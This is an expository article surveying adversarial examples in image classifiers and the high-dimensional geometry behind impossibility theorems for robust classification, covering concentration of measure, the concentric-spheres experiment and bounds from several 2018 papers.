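# Whether high-dimensional geometry makes robust concept alignment impossible

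## What would it mean for a machine's concept to match a human one?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are long formulas with millions of adjustable numbers. A training procedure tunes these numbers on labelled pictures until the network gives the right answers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took photographs that AlexNet, a leading network of the time, classified correctly, and computed a faint pattern to add to each one. A person can hardly tell the altered photographs from the originals. The paper prints a random selection of the altered photographs, and AlexNet labelled every one of them "ostrich". Across 64 altered photographs, the change averaged 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness), which is less than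 two of the 255 steps in which an ordinary image file records brightness.

Such an input is called an adversarial example. People still give it the same label as before, but the classifier gives it a wrong one. Random noise has much less effect. On handwritten digits, computed changes averaging about 0.06 reduced two small networks to zero accuracy, while random noise of 0.1 caused no errors in either. Some of the altered digits also fooled networks with a different design or different training pictures, so the weakness is not limited to one network.

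Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, concluded that networks that do very well on test pictures "are not learning the true underlying concepts" behind the labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the weaker claim that networks fail to learn the concepts *robustly*, so a network may have roughly the right concept but apply it unreliably. Malik and Naseer (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, found that language models that take images as input still drop to near-zero performance under adversarial attacks if they lack special protection. Perhaps better training will fix this, or perhaps no training can because the cause lies in the space that images occupy.

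### Images as points, concepts as regions

A computer stores a colour image as a list of numbers, three for each pixel. A picture of 32×32 pixels takes 3,072 numbers, and one of 224×224 takes 150,528. If each number is a coordinate between 0 and 1, the picture is a point in a cube with 3,072 or 150,528 dimensions, and changing the picture slightly moves the point a short distance. The cube contains every possible picture of that size, nearly all of which look like coloured static.

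A classifier labels every point in the cube, dividing the cube into one region per label. Even static gets a label, because a standard classifier has no "none of these" label. The acceptance region of a concept is the set of inputs that a classifier, or a person, assigns to it.

People usually mean more by a concept than the region. Two classifiers may give the same label to every cat photograph in a collection, even though one uses ears and whiskers and the other uses the texture of fur. A concept is therefore best treated as a region together with the features the classifier uses to define it. A feature is any pattern in the input that helps to predict the label.

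### Measuring a small change

A change to an image is a list of differences, one per pixel value. The ℓ2 norm of the change is its Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Its ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute difference. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change an attacker may make, measured in a stated norm.

On 32×32 images, the usual budgets are 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm. The ℓ∞ budget lets an attacker shift all 3,072 values at once by up to eight brightness steps each. The ℓ2 budget lets the attacker shift a single value by half its range, or all of them by a little over two steps each. Both budgets allow only small changes in Euclidean distance. The largest change under the ℓ∞ budget has a length of about 1.7, while two images of random static are typically about 22.6 apart.

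Goodfellow and colleagues used simple arithmetic to explain why such a small change can matter. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. Shifting every value by ε in whichever direction raises the sum increases it by ε × m × n, where n is the number of values and m is the average size of the weights. The ℓ∞ norm of the change is ε however many values there are, but the effect on the sum grows with n. If ε is one brightness step, changing 3,072 values moves the sum as far as taking 12 values with average-sized weights from dark to full brightness. With 150,528 values, the equivalent is about 590, provided the average weight size stays the same. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave enough like this linear sum to share its weakness. They showed that a change the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image could alter the answer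 of GoogLeNet, a much larger network. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints their example, in which the change makes GoogLeNet classify a picture of a panda as a gibbon.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly under every change within the budget. Calculating it exactly is intractable in general, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench*, so researchers run strong attacks and count the inputs that are still classified correctly. The result is an upper bound, since a better attack may cause more errors. For example, one defence on RobustBench, the public leaderboard that grew out of that paper, scored 18.5% against the standard set of attacks and 7.4% against a stronger attack.

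The main way to raise robust accuracy is adversarial training, which means training a network on inputs that an attacker has perturbed to fool it, so that its answers become stable. Szegedy and colleagues had already mixed adversarial examples into the training data. Mądry and colleagues gave the idea its usual form, a contest between two optimisations:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

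Here θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, x for a training image, y for its label, L for the loss (a measure of how wrong the network's answer is) and S for the set of allowed changes to the image. The inner step searches for the allowed change to each image that raises the loss most. The outer step adjusts the network to lower the loss on the changed images. The two steps alternate throughout training.

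Adversarial training is partly effective. On the leaderboard for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 photographs in ten classes, the network of Mądry and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 44.0% at 8/255, and the best entry, from 2024, has 73.7%. Robust networks are, however, less accurate on unaltered images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the robust networks on four such leaderboards with ordinarily trained networks of the same or similar design, and found average losses of between 3.5 and 17.5 percentage points.

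### Four kinds of match

When someone claims that a network's concept of a cat matches the human one, the claim could mean any of the following:

- *Ordinary match*: the network and people give the same labels to ordinary inputs, the kind that fill training and test collections.
- *Robust match*: they also give the same labels after any change within a small budget.
- *Global match*: they give the same labels over the whole input space, static included, so that their acceptance regions coincide.
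- *Feature match*: they arrive at their labels by means of the same features.

Global match implies ordinary and robust match, but those two imply little about global match. The ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 around a 32×32 image fills less than one part in 10^3,690 of the cube of possible images, so a network could be perfectly robust around every photograph ever taken and still disagree with people almost everywhere else. Global match does not guarantee feature match, because two quite different procedures can in principle produce the same labels on every input.

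*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy experiment in which a network achieves ordinary match without feature match or global match. A small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, and anyone looking only at its score would have concluded that it had the concept of a star. When the shapes were put in random places, it did no better than guessing. Feature match fails because the network had learned to use position, while people use shape. Global match fails too, because people still recognize a star in a corner where only moons had appeared. The same thing happens with real photographs, where a network may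 classify cows well on grass but fail on a cow at the beach.

Moving a star across a picture changes many pixels by a large amount, so the toy case doesn't test robust match. An ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench provides a test. It labels 94.78% of the test images correctly, but its robust accuracy is 0.0%, meaning that for every image it labels correctly, an attacker can find a change within the budget that makes it wrong. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) studies a network with the same design and scores. The paper is also relevant to global match because it shows images that look like noise to people but that a network labels "cat" with high confidence.

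### Three definitions of an adversarial example

So far, an adversarial example has been an altered input that the classifier gets wrong but that people judge as they did before. Proofs need a more exact definition, and *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) compares three from the literature. Let x be the original input, x′ the altered one, f the classifier and c(x) the correct label of x.

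| Definition | The attack succeeds if | Can it succeed against a perfect classifier? |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | f(x′) ≠ f(x): the answer changes | Yes |
| Error set | f(x′) ≠ c(x′): the altered input is one that the classifier labels wrongly | No |
| Corrupted instance | f(x′) ≠ c(x): the answer departs from the original's true label | Yes |

The three coincide when the classifier labels the original correctly and the small change doesn't alter the true label. Then f(x), c(x) and c(x′) are all the same label, so comparing the new answer with any of them gives the same result. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) note in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* that accurate classifiers and small budgets nearly meet both conditions in practice.

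Without those conditions, the definitions can give very different results for the same classifier. Diochnos and colleagues work with strings of on-off switches. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" only when four particular switches are on, but a classifier has learned to answer "yes" only when a hundred particular switches are on. If all the switches are set at random, an attacker must flip about 50 on average to change the classifier's answer, so it is very robust by the prediction-change definition. But the attacker needs at most five flips to cause an error, because turning on whichever of the four switches are off makes the correct answer "yes" while the classifier still answers "no". The classifier is fragile by the error-set definition because its answer stays the same when the correct answer changes.

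If a small change to an input really turns one thing into another, a perfect classifier correctly changes its answer. This is a successful attack under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, but not under the error-set definition. So the choice of definition determines whether an impossibility theorem can apply to classifiers that make no mistakes.

All this takes the truth, c, as given, and for images it usually comes from people. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues assume that each input has exactly one true label, such as the label a person would give it. That is reasonable for photographs but doubtful for static, because a person would give it none of the ten labels. Global match is therefore harder to define precisely than robust match. Benchmarks also reuse the original image's label for each altered version, on the assumption that changes within the budget are too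 small to affect what a person sees.

An attack sometimes changes an image so much that its original label no longer fits. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) examined the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images on which attacks had beaten their best network, which leads the leaderboard with 73.7% accuracy under attack. They judged that 727 of the altered images no longer fitted their original labels. On 39% of those 727, the network chose the same new label as most of the human raters. The benchmark counts these answers as errors because it uses the corrupted-instance definition, but they are correct under the error-set definition if people's labels are taken as the truth. The study was small, with only four raters, three from the research team and the language model GPT-4. Still, 727 images are about 7% of the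 test set, enough to matter when the best networks differ by a point or two.

The dispute over geometry is mainly about whether a machine's concept can match a human one robustly. One view is that it can't, because almost every input in a high-dimensional space is a small change away from being misclassified, whatever the classifier and its training. The other view is that natural images of each class occupy such tiny, well-separated parts of that space that the theorems behind the first view don't apply, and that adversarial training already moves networks towards features that people recognise.

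## How can a rare error lie close to almost every input?

In a space with thousands of dimensions, a classifier may mislabel only one input in a million and still have an error close to most inputs, no matter how the errors are arranged. On a flat map, errors that rare could all sit in one small patch, far from most of the map. The difference comes from concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces, almost all probability lies close to any set that holds at least half of it.

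### Why nearly all of a sphere lies near its equator

The simplest example is the sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, which consists of all lists of n numbers whose squares add up to 1. A point chosen at random on the sphere lands in a region with probability equal to that region's share of the surface. The squares of its coordinates average 1/n, so a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√n. That is 0.58 in three dimensions and 0.018 in 3,072, the number of values in a 32×32 colour image.

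If we treat one coordinate as height above an equator, almost the whole surface of a sphere in 3,072 dimensions lies within a few hundredths of height zero. Klartag (2025), in *Isoperimetric inequalities in high-dimensional convex sets*, points out that the choice of coordinate makes no difference because a sphere looks the same from every direction. Most of the surface is therefore close to any equator we choose.

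The ε-expansion of a set contains every point that is at most ε away from the set. On a globe, with ε at a tenth of the radius, the expansion of the southern hemisphere takes in a strip about 640 km wide north of the equator, and the total rises from 50% of the surface to 55%. For a sphere in n dimensions, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, use a bound from the mathematical literature. The ε-expansion of a half-sphere covers a share of at least

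1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

Here ε is a distance along the surface. The straight-line ℓ2 distance between two points is never longer, so the bound holds for ℓ2 as well.

For n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is −3,071 × 0.01/2, or about −15.4. The exponential is then 2.1 in ten million, and multiplying it by √(π/8), which is 0.63, gives 1.3 in ten million. So all but about one point in ten million lie in the southern half or within 0.1 of it. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) notes that two random points on such a sphere are typically √2, or about 1.41, apart, so 0.1 is a short distance.

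In ten dimensions, the formula guarantees only a 40% share after the same step, which is useless because the half-sphere covers 50% before any expansion. The true share is about 61%, based on the exact formula for the area of a spherical cap in *Metric Entropy and Concentration of Measure in Classical Spaces*, so the step adds only about 11 percentage points.

### From half-spheres to errors of any shape

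A classifier's errors need not form a half-sphere or any other regular shape. The French mathematician Paul Lévy proved that, of all sets that cover half the sphere, the half-sphere has the smallest ε-expansion. This result is called the isoperimetric inequality on the sphere. The bound for the half-sphere therefore holds for every set that covers half the surface or more, even one made of stripes or scattered specks.

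Some points may still be far from the set. For example, the north pole is a quarter turn, or 1.57 radians, from the southern half. But such points make up almost none of the surface. As Ball (1997) writes in *An Elementary Introduction to Modern Convex Geometry*, measure and distance on the sphere "don't match".

*Measure Concentration for the Sphere*, a set of lecture notes, gives a short proof that shows where the dimension comes in. Let A be any half of the sphere, and let B be the points more than δ away from it. Joining every point of A and of B to the centre gives two solid cones. Because A and B are at least δ apart, the midpoint between any point of one cone and any point of the other lies within √(1 − δ²/4) of the centre, so all the midpoints fit inside a slightly smaller ball. By the Brunn–Minkowski theorem, the volume of the set of midpoints is at least the geometric mean of the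 two cones' volumes.

Multiplying a ball's radius by r multiplies its volume by r to the power n, so when n is large, a slightly smaller ball has a far smaller volume. The cone over A fills half of the original ball, so the cone over B must be tiny for the geometric mean of their volumes to be no larger than the smaller ball's volume. B's share is therefore at most 2·exp(−nδ²/4), which is just under one in a thousand for n = 3,072 and δ = 0.1. This bound is much weaker than the first but has the same form.

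The result above applies to sets that cover at least half the sphere, while a good classifier's errors cover very little of it. But even a small error set has a large expansion. Consider a classifier that errs on one point in a million on the sphere in 3,072 dimensions. If the 0.1-expansion of its errors covered less than half the sphere, the points outside the expansion would cover more than half, and all but 1.3 in ten million points would lie within 0.1 of them. This is impossible, because the errors all lie more than 0.1 away from those outside points and make up ten in ten million. The 0.1-expansion of the errors therefore covers at least half the sphere. Expanding by another 0.1 covers all but about one point in ten million, so almost every point lies within 0.2 of an error, whatever the shape of the error set.

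The same reasoning works in any space with a distance and a probability measure. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues define the space's concentration function as the largest share of probability that can lie more than ε away from a set holding at least half the probability. Where this function falls quickly as ε grows, small sets of errors lie close to almost every input. Theorems about the cube and more general distributions start from this fact.

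### A classifier with no visible errors

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) built a task in which this geometry holds exactly. They drew random points from two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and trained networks to tell which sphere each point came from. A point's distance from the centre is enough to classify it perfectly.

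Their first network had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. They trained it for a million steps with 50 new points per step, 50 million in all. They then tested it on 10 million random points from each sphere, and it made no mistakes.

They then attacked it by starting from a random point and taking small steps that raised the network's loss, rescaling the point to its original length after each step. The rescaling kept the point on its sphere, so its true label could not change. If the network classified the starting point correctly, all three definitions of an adversarial example agree on whether the attack succeeds.

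The attack found errors near typical points. On the inner sphere, the nearest error it found was 0.18 away on average. When Gilmer and colleagues drew 10,000 random points on that sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart. The true average distance to the nearest error may be shorter than 0.18, since the attack can miss the nearest one.

Two-dimensional slices through the space help show how the network can look flawless. In a slice along random directions, the network's boundary was close to the ideal circle midway between the two spheres. In a slice along two directions found by the attack, the network misclassified the entire circle where the slice cut the outer sphere. Random test points almost never fall near such a slice.

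The effect depended on the dimension. When Gilmer and colleagues repeated the training in fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack stopped finding errors, though this doesn't prove there were none. In 100 dimensions the mean distance settled at about 0.7, and in 500 at about 0.18.

### How far away can the errors be?

Gilmer and colleagues then proved a limit that applies to any classifier on this task. Let p be its accuracy on the inner sphere, at least one half and below 1, and let d be the mean distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest error. Then

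d ≤ O(Φ⁻¹(p)/√n)

In a normal distribution, or bell curve, a share p of the values lie below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above the mean. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. The O stands for a constant factor, which was close to 1 in simulations of spherical caps.

The proof again uses the isoperimetric inequality. Among error sets of a given size, a cap around a pole lies farthest from the other points on average. Height on a high-dimensional sphere follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 1/√n, so a cap that holds 1% of the surface starts at a height of about 2.33/√n. The cap therefore reaches almost to the equator, and typical points, which lie near the equator, are only about 2.33/√n away from it.

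In 500 dimensions, √n is 22.4, and with a 1% error rate the mean distance can be at most about 0.10. Doubling that limit would require an error rate of about 1.6 in a million, the share of points beyond 4.65 standard deviations, which is roughly 6,000 times lower than 1%. The table applies the formula to spheres of radius 1, with the constant set to 1.

| Error rate | Largest mean distance, n = 500 | n = 3,072 | n = 150,528 |
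|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.104 | 0.042 | 0.006 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.166 | 0.067 | 0.010 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.213 | 0.086 | 0.012 |

Making errors 10,000 times rarer roughly doubles the distance, while going from 500 dimensions to 150,528 divides it by about 17.

A theorem of this kind gives only the best possible case, so real networks could do much worse. To test this, Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on datasets ranging from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply. The largest design had eight layers and 29 million parameters. In every network with a measurable error rate, the mean distance from a typical point to the nearest error was close to the theoretical maximum for that error rate. The fragility on this task therefore came from the error rate and the geometry, not from badly shaped boundaries.

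Gilmer and colleagues also concluded that adversarial examples on the spheres are not a special kind of error. The correctly classified points cover far more than half of the sphere, so almost every error is close to one of them. A defence therefore could not detect adversarial examples by looking for a feature that other errors lack.

### A network with no errors at all

The limit grows without bound as the accuracy approaches 1, and at exactly 1 there is no error set for it to apply to. Gilmer and colleagues showed that a trained network can reach an accuracy of exactly 1, using a simpler design called the quadratic network. This network in effect rotates the input, squares each coordinate, multiplies each square by a learned number α, and adds the results. It classifies the input as "outer sphere" if the sum is above 1.

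With this design, we can tell whether errors exist from the values of α, without running an attack. On the inner sphere the squares add up to 1, so the weighted sum cannot exceed 1 if every α is at most 1. On the outer sphere the squares add up to 1.69, so the weighted sum cannot fall below 1 if every α is at least 1/1.69, or about 0.59. The network is perfect exactly when all 500 values of α lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on an unlimited supply of new points, all 500 values were in that range.

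The theorem in the spheres paper shows that a classifier that makes some mistakes on the spheres must make them close to most points, but the geometry does not make mistakes unavoidable. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe the paper as showing that adversarial examples exist even for an optimal classifier, and the perfect quadratic network is a counterexample. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* also obtains a robust classifier for the same task, using features computed from the distances between data points.

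Gilmer and colleagues also trained the quadratic network on less data, a fixed set of a million points. It still made no errors on 20 million random test points, but most of its α values were outside the permitted range. The paper gives conflicting figures for this network. One passage gives 325 wrong values out of 500 (65%) and an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰, while the histogram's caption gives 394 wrong values and an estimated error rate of 10⁻¹¹.

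The network can give right answers with so many wrong values of α because it adds up 500 terms. On the inner sphere, the squared coordinates of a random point average 1/500. Individual squares vary widely, but the variations largely even out over so many axes, so the weighted sum is usually close to the average α. If that average is about 0.8, the values that are too high and too low cancel out. An error requires a point with an unusual amount of its length on the axes where α is too high. A random point is almost never like this, but an attacker can search for one.

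A classifier can be accurate while ignoring most of its input. Gilmer and colleagues estimate that a rule for telling apart two such spheres in 2,000 dimensions could disregard 62% of the coordinates and still be wrong only about once in 10¹⁴ tries. This is an extreme case of ordinary match without feature match, because the rule gives the true label for practically every random point but never computes the length that defines the labels. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that image classifiers may likewise have many ways to score well without understanding the task as people do.

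Ordinary training can also move a network away from a perfect solution. When Gilmer and colleagues started a quadratic network with every α in the permitted range and continued training, its average loss fell, but within 1,000 training steps the attack could find errors again. A network can lower its average loss while getting much worse on a few very rare points.

### Noise around a photograph

Photographs do not fill a sphere evenly, so Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, reads the sphere theorem as "a warning about geometry" that does not rule out robustness on real images. But random noise does have the geometry the theorem requires, and it can be added to any photograph. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used noisy images to look for the same link between error and distance in image classifiers.

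If we add a random amount from a bell curve with standard deviation σ to each of an image's n pixel values, almost all the noisy versions lie at a distance of about σ√n from the original. If σ is 0.1 and the image has 3,072 values, that distance is 5.54. If the classifier gets 1% of the noisy versions wrong, the isoperimetric inequality for the bell curve implies that at least half of all the noisy versions lie within 2.33 × 0.1, or about 0.23, of an error.

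The inequality applies to the noisy images but not to the clean photograph at their center. But if the boundary of the error set is flat, the nearest error to the clean photograph is also 0.23 away, less than half the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Ford and colleagues measured the distance to the nearest error from both clean and noisy images, for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. For clean images, most distances were close to what a flat boundary would give, and for noisy images, most were close to the maximum the inequality allows.

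A network with adversarial training departed most clearly from the flat-boundary prediction, because its errors lay farther from clean photographs than that prediction implies. It also tolerated more noise before its error rate reached 1%, and Ford and colleagues attribute most of its gain in robustness on noisy images to its lower error rates under noise.

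## What do the impossibility theorems prove, and on what conditions?

The spheres theorem covers a single artificial task, but four papers from 2018 apply the same geometry to much wider settings. Each shows that if inputs are spread out in a particular way, almost every input lies close to an adversarial example, whatever the classifier. The papers differ in how they require inputs to be spread out and in how they define an adversarial example. These two choices determine whether a result applies to classifiers that make no mistakes, and what it would imply about matching human concepts.

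### Classes spread through the cube

Shafahi and colleagues treat a class such as "cat" as a probability distribution over the cube of all possible images with n values. Where the density of the class is 5, its images are five times as common as they would be if the class were spread evenly over the cube. U is the highest density the class reaches anywhere. It is at least 1, and equals 1 only if the class is spread evenly, which would make its images indistinguishable from static.

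The classifier may be anything that gives each point one label, and the theorem applies to any class whose label covers at most half the cube. At most one label can cover more than that. The theorem uses the corrupted-instance definition. For a random image of the class, with probability at least

1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε)

the classifier either mislabels the image already or mislabels some version of it within an ℓ2 distance of ε. The theorem as printed has 2π in the exponent instead of π. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues went back to the proof and corrected it.

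The proof takes five steps:

1. Begin with a different space, in which each of the n coordinates is an independent draw from a standard bell curve. There, any set that holds at least half the probability has a t-expansion that holds at least Φ(t), the share of a bell curve below t.
2. Replace every coordinate z by Φ(z). This carries the bell-curve points into the cube and spreads them evenly over it. The slope of Φ never exceeds 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, so the map shrinks every distance to at most 0.4 of its former size.
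3. A step of ε in the cube therefore reaches at least as much as a step of about 2.5ε in the bell-curve space. Any set that fills half the cube or more has an ε-expansion of volume at least Φ(2.5ε), which is at least 1 − exp(−πε²)/(2πε).
4. Apply this to all the points that the classifier does not assign to the class. They fill at least half the cube, so the points more than ε away from them, the safe points, have a volume of at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε).
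5. The class may crowd into the safe points, but its density there is at most U. So no more than U times that volume of its probability is safe.

If U and ε are both 1, at least 99.3% of the class is misclassified or open to attack. The number of dimensions does not appear in the bound, but a step of 1 is smaller relative to the distances between images when there are more dimensions. Two images of random static are typically 22.6 apart at 32×32 pixels and about 158 apart at 224×224.

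The condition on U matters most. Suppose a class were spread evenly, except that every pixel value stayed in the middle half of its range. For 32×32 images, the class would fill a box that takes up one part in 2^3,072 of the cube, so U would be about 10^925. The bound would then guarantee nothing until ε reached about 26, which is more than the distance between two images of static. A better proof would not help, because a classifier could give the class's label to the whole box and everything within a distance of 5. The class would then be perfectly robust to perturbations up to that size, as long as no other class came near it.

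Shafahi and colleagues also prove a weaker result that does not depend on U. At least one image of a class has an adversarial example within ε if the images the class can produce fill at least ½·exp(−πε²) of the cube, which is 2.2% for ε = 1. The class in the middle half of the range also fills far less than that.

### Why the bound is weak for ℓ∞

The theorem is weak for the ℓ∞ budgets that most benchmarks use, such as 8/255. Its bound is the same for ℓ∞ as for ℓ2, but an ℓ∞ budget of 1 lets an attacker turn any image into any other, so only budgets well below 1 are of interest. At 8/255, the bound is negative even when U is 1.

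This is mostly a fact about the cube, not a gap in the proof. Suppose a classifier answers "cat" whenever the first pixel value is above one half. The points with other labels fill half the cube. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 expands them to only 53% of it, because the attacker can change the first value by at most 8/255 and gains nothing from changing the other 3,071. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 expands the same set to the whole cube, because the attacker can use all of it on the first value. Shafahi and colleagues note that sets of this kind nearly match their bound, so no theorem that covers every classifier could give a much stronger bound for ℓ∞.

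The guarantee improves for labels with very small regions. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so at least one label covers at most a thousandth of the cube. If a class were spread evenly over exactly a thousandth of the cube, U would be 1,000, and a sharper form of the bound would place just under a quarter of its images within 8/255 of another label.

The theorem is stronger for attacks that change only a few values, by any amount. An attacker who can change k of the n values succeeds on at least a fraction 1 − 2U·exp(−k²/n) of the class, counting images the classifier already gets wrong. When U = 1, changing 128 of the 3,072 values in a 32×32 image is enough to succeed on 99% of the class.

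### The ways out that Shafahi and colleagues list

The most important way around the theorem is a very high U. If the images of a class lie on a thin surface inside the cube, the class has no volume and U is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues answer that an attacker can first add a little random noise to every pixel, which gives the class some volume, and then attack the noisy image. This makes U finite, but the noisy versions of one photograph still fill almost none of the cube, so U stays enormous unless the class contains an astronomical number of distinct photographs.

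A classifier could also answer "I don't know". The labelled regions might then be tiny, and an attacker might be unable to reach a wrong label. But the attacker could still push images into "I don't know" because, under the theorem, that is another answer that differs from the right one. Such a classifier would at least treat static more as people do.

Two further suggestions are to compress images to fewer dimensions before classifying them, and to rely on adversarial examples being too hard to compute. Compression can help only if it preserves the information the classifier needs to stay accurate.

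### Images from a smooth generator

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that images come from a generator, a function that turns a list of d random numbers into an image. These numbers, called latent, are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The generator must also be smooth. In the simplest version, this means that two lists a distance t apart give images at most L·t apart, for some fixed L.

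Fawzi and colleagues use the prediction-change definition, so true labels play no part. They divide the latent space according to the label that the classifier gives to each resulting image, and apply the bell-curve inequality there. If no label takes more than half the images, then for a share of at least

1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/(2L²))

of the images, the generator can produce another image within a distance η that gets a different label. For η = 2L, the share is 83%. More labels make things worse. At a distance of L, the general form of the theorem gives 68% for two equally common labels, 89% for ten and 98% for a thousand.

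Whether 2L is a small distance depends on d. Fawzi and colleagues rescale the images so that their average length matches that of the latent list, about √d. If L is 1 after rescaling, a change of 2L is a fifth of an image's average length for d = 100 and a fiftieth for d = 10,000. This ratio does not depend on the number of pixels. A picture with 150,528 values could still come from a generator with few latent numbers, and the theorem would then allow considerable robustness.

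The generator could have produced the altered image, so by assumption it is a natural image. An attacker who can also add noise that the generator could not produce needs at most the same distance, and may need much less. A classifier can limit this advantage by giving every picture the label of the nearest image the generator can make. Fawzi and colleagues prove that this attacker then needs at least half the distance needed by an attacker limited to generated images.

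The generator doesn't have to match the real distribution exactly either. If moving probability by an average distance of δ turns the generator's distribution into the real one, the upper bound on the average distance to a label change rises by only δ.

To see what the theorem implies in practice, Fawzi and colleagues trained a generator with 100 latent numbers on CIFAR-10 and estimated how smooth it was. Their bound implies that any classifier's answer can be altered for a quarter of the images by a change of at most 10% of the image's length. For the same quarter, attacks altered the answer of an adversarially trained network with a change of 0.2%, and of an ordinary network with 0.02%. The bound is 50 times the first figure and 500 times the second. Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge that part of this gap may come from a cautious estimate of smoothness. Even so, the bound cannot explain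 why these networks fail at such small changes.

### Any classifier that errs on a concentrated space

The theorem in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) applies to any set of inputs with a distance and a probability distribution. It uses the error-set definition and depends on the distance and distribution only through the concentration function α.

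If the classifier's error rate is above α(b₁), then more than half of all inputs lie within b₁ of an error. If α(b₂) is also at most γ, then at least a share 1 − γ of all inputs lie within b₁ + b₂ of an error. The proof uses the same two-step expansion as the sphere example with one error in a million, with α in place of the sphere's formula. Exact isoperimetric inequalities give better constants, but using α makes the result apply wherever mathematicians have shown that α falls quickly. Mahloujifar and colleagues list spheres, balls and cubes, bell-curve distributions, the rotations of n-dimensional space and the orderings of n objects as examples.

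The most general item on their list is the product space, in which the coordinates of an input are independent of one another. The individual coordinates may follow any distributions at all. The distance is the Hamming distance, which counts how many coordinates differ between two inputs. If a classifier errs on a share e of a product space, the share of inputs within b changed coordinates of an error is at least

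1 − exp(−b²/n)/e

With an error rate of 1%, an attacker can cause errors on 99% of inputs by changing 169 of 3,072 coordinates (5.5%), or 1,178 of 150,528 (0.8%). But a changed coordinate may take any value, so the change may be easy to see. The result also assumes that coordinates are independent, which is a severe condition for images because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours.

*Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that when the coordinates are independent, an attacker can find adversarial examples in polynomial time unless the classifier's error rate is negligible. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n, so computational difficulty doesn't prevent the attack.

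Mahloujifar and colleagues add a version for changes in prediction, which can apply to a perfect classifier. They also note that any set of unwanted inputs can replace the error set. That set could be the inputs on which a network and a person disagree.

### A single inequality behind several results

Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, derives limits of this kind from a condition on each class, known as Talagrand's transportation-cost inequality. Let μ be the distribution of the class and ν any other distribution over the same inputs. The condition is

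W₂(ν, μ) ≤ σ · √(2·KL(ν‖μ))

The left side is the transport distance, the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability must move to turn μ into ν. KL is the relative entropy, which measures how much ν's probabilities differ from μ's, regardless of distance. If ν is μ restricted to a set that holds a share p of the class, KL is ln(1/p). So the inequality limits how far even a rare part of the class can be from the class as a whole.

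The proof is short. Suppose the classifier gets a share e of the class wrong, and a share s is safe, meaning more than ε away from every error. Moving probability from the errors to the safe inputs covers a distance of at least ε. Going by way of the whole class costs at most σ√(2 ln(1/e)) for the first leg and σ√(2 ln(1/s)) for the second, so ε can be no larger than the sum of the two. Once ε exceeds the critical budget

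ε* = σ · √(2 ln(1/e))

the safe share must be small to make up the difference, and it is at most exp(−(ε − ε*)²/(2σ²)). At twice the critical budget, the robust accuracy on the class is no higher than the original error rate. With a 1% error rate ε* is about 3σ, and with one error in a million it is about 5.3σ.

Dohmatob presents the theorem as a generalisation of earlier ones because it includes several of their settings as special cases. A sphere of radius 1 satisfies the inequality with σ = 1/√(n − 1), a class made by a generator of smoothness L with σ = L, and an evenly filled cube with σ = 1/√(2π). As stated, however, the theorem does not cover perfect classifiers, because ε* becomes infinite when e is zero.

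The theorem matters in practice only if σ is small. For a class that follows a bell curve in every direction, σ must be at least the standard deviation in the direction where the class varies most. Overall brightness is one such direction. If photographs of cats differ in brightness with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel value, then σ for 32×32 images is at least 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5. With a 1% error rate, the critical budget is almost 17, more than thirty times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Dohmatob measures distance along the surface that the class occupies, so that altered inputs could still belong to the class. For a class that fills the whole space, this is the ordinary ℓ2 distance.

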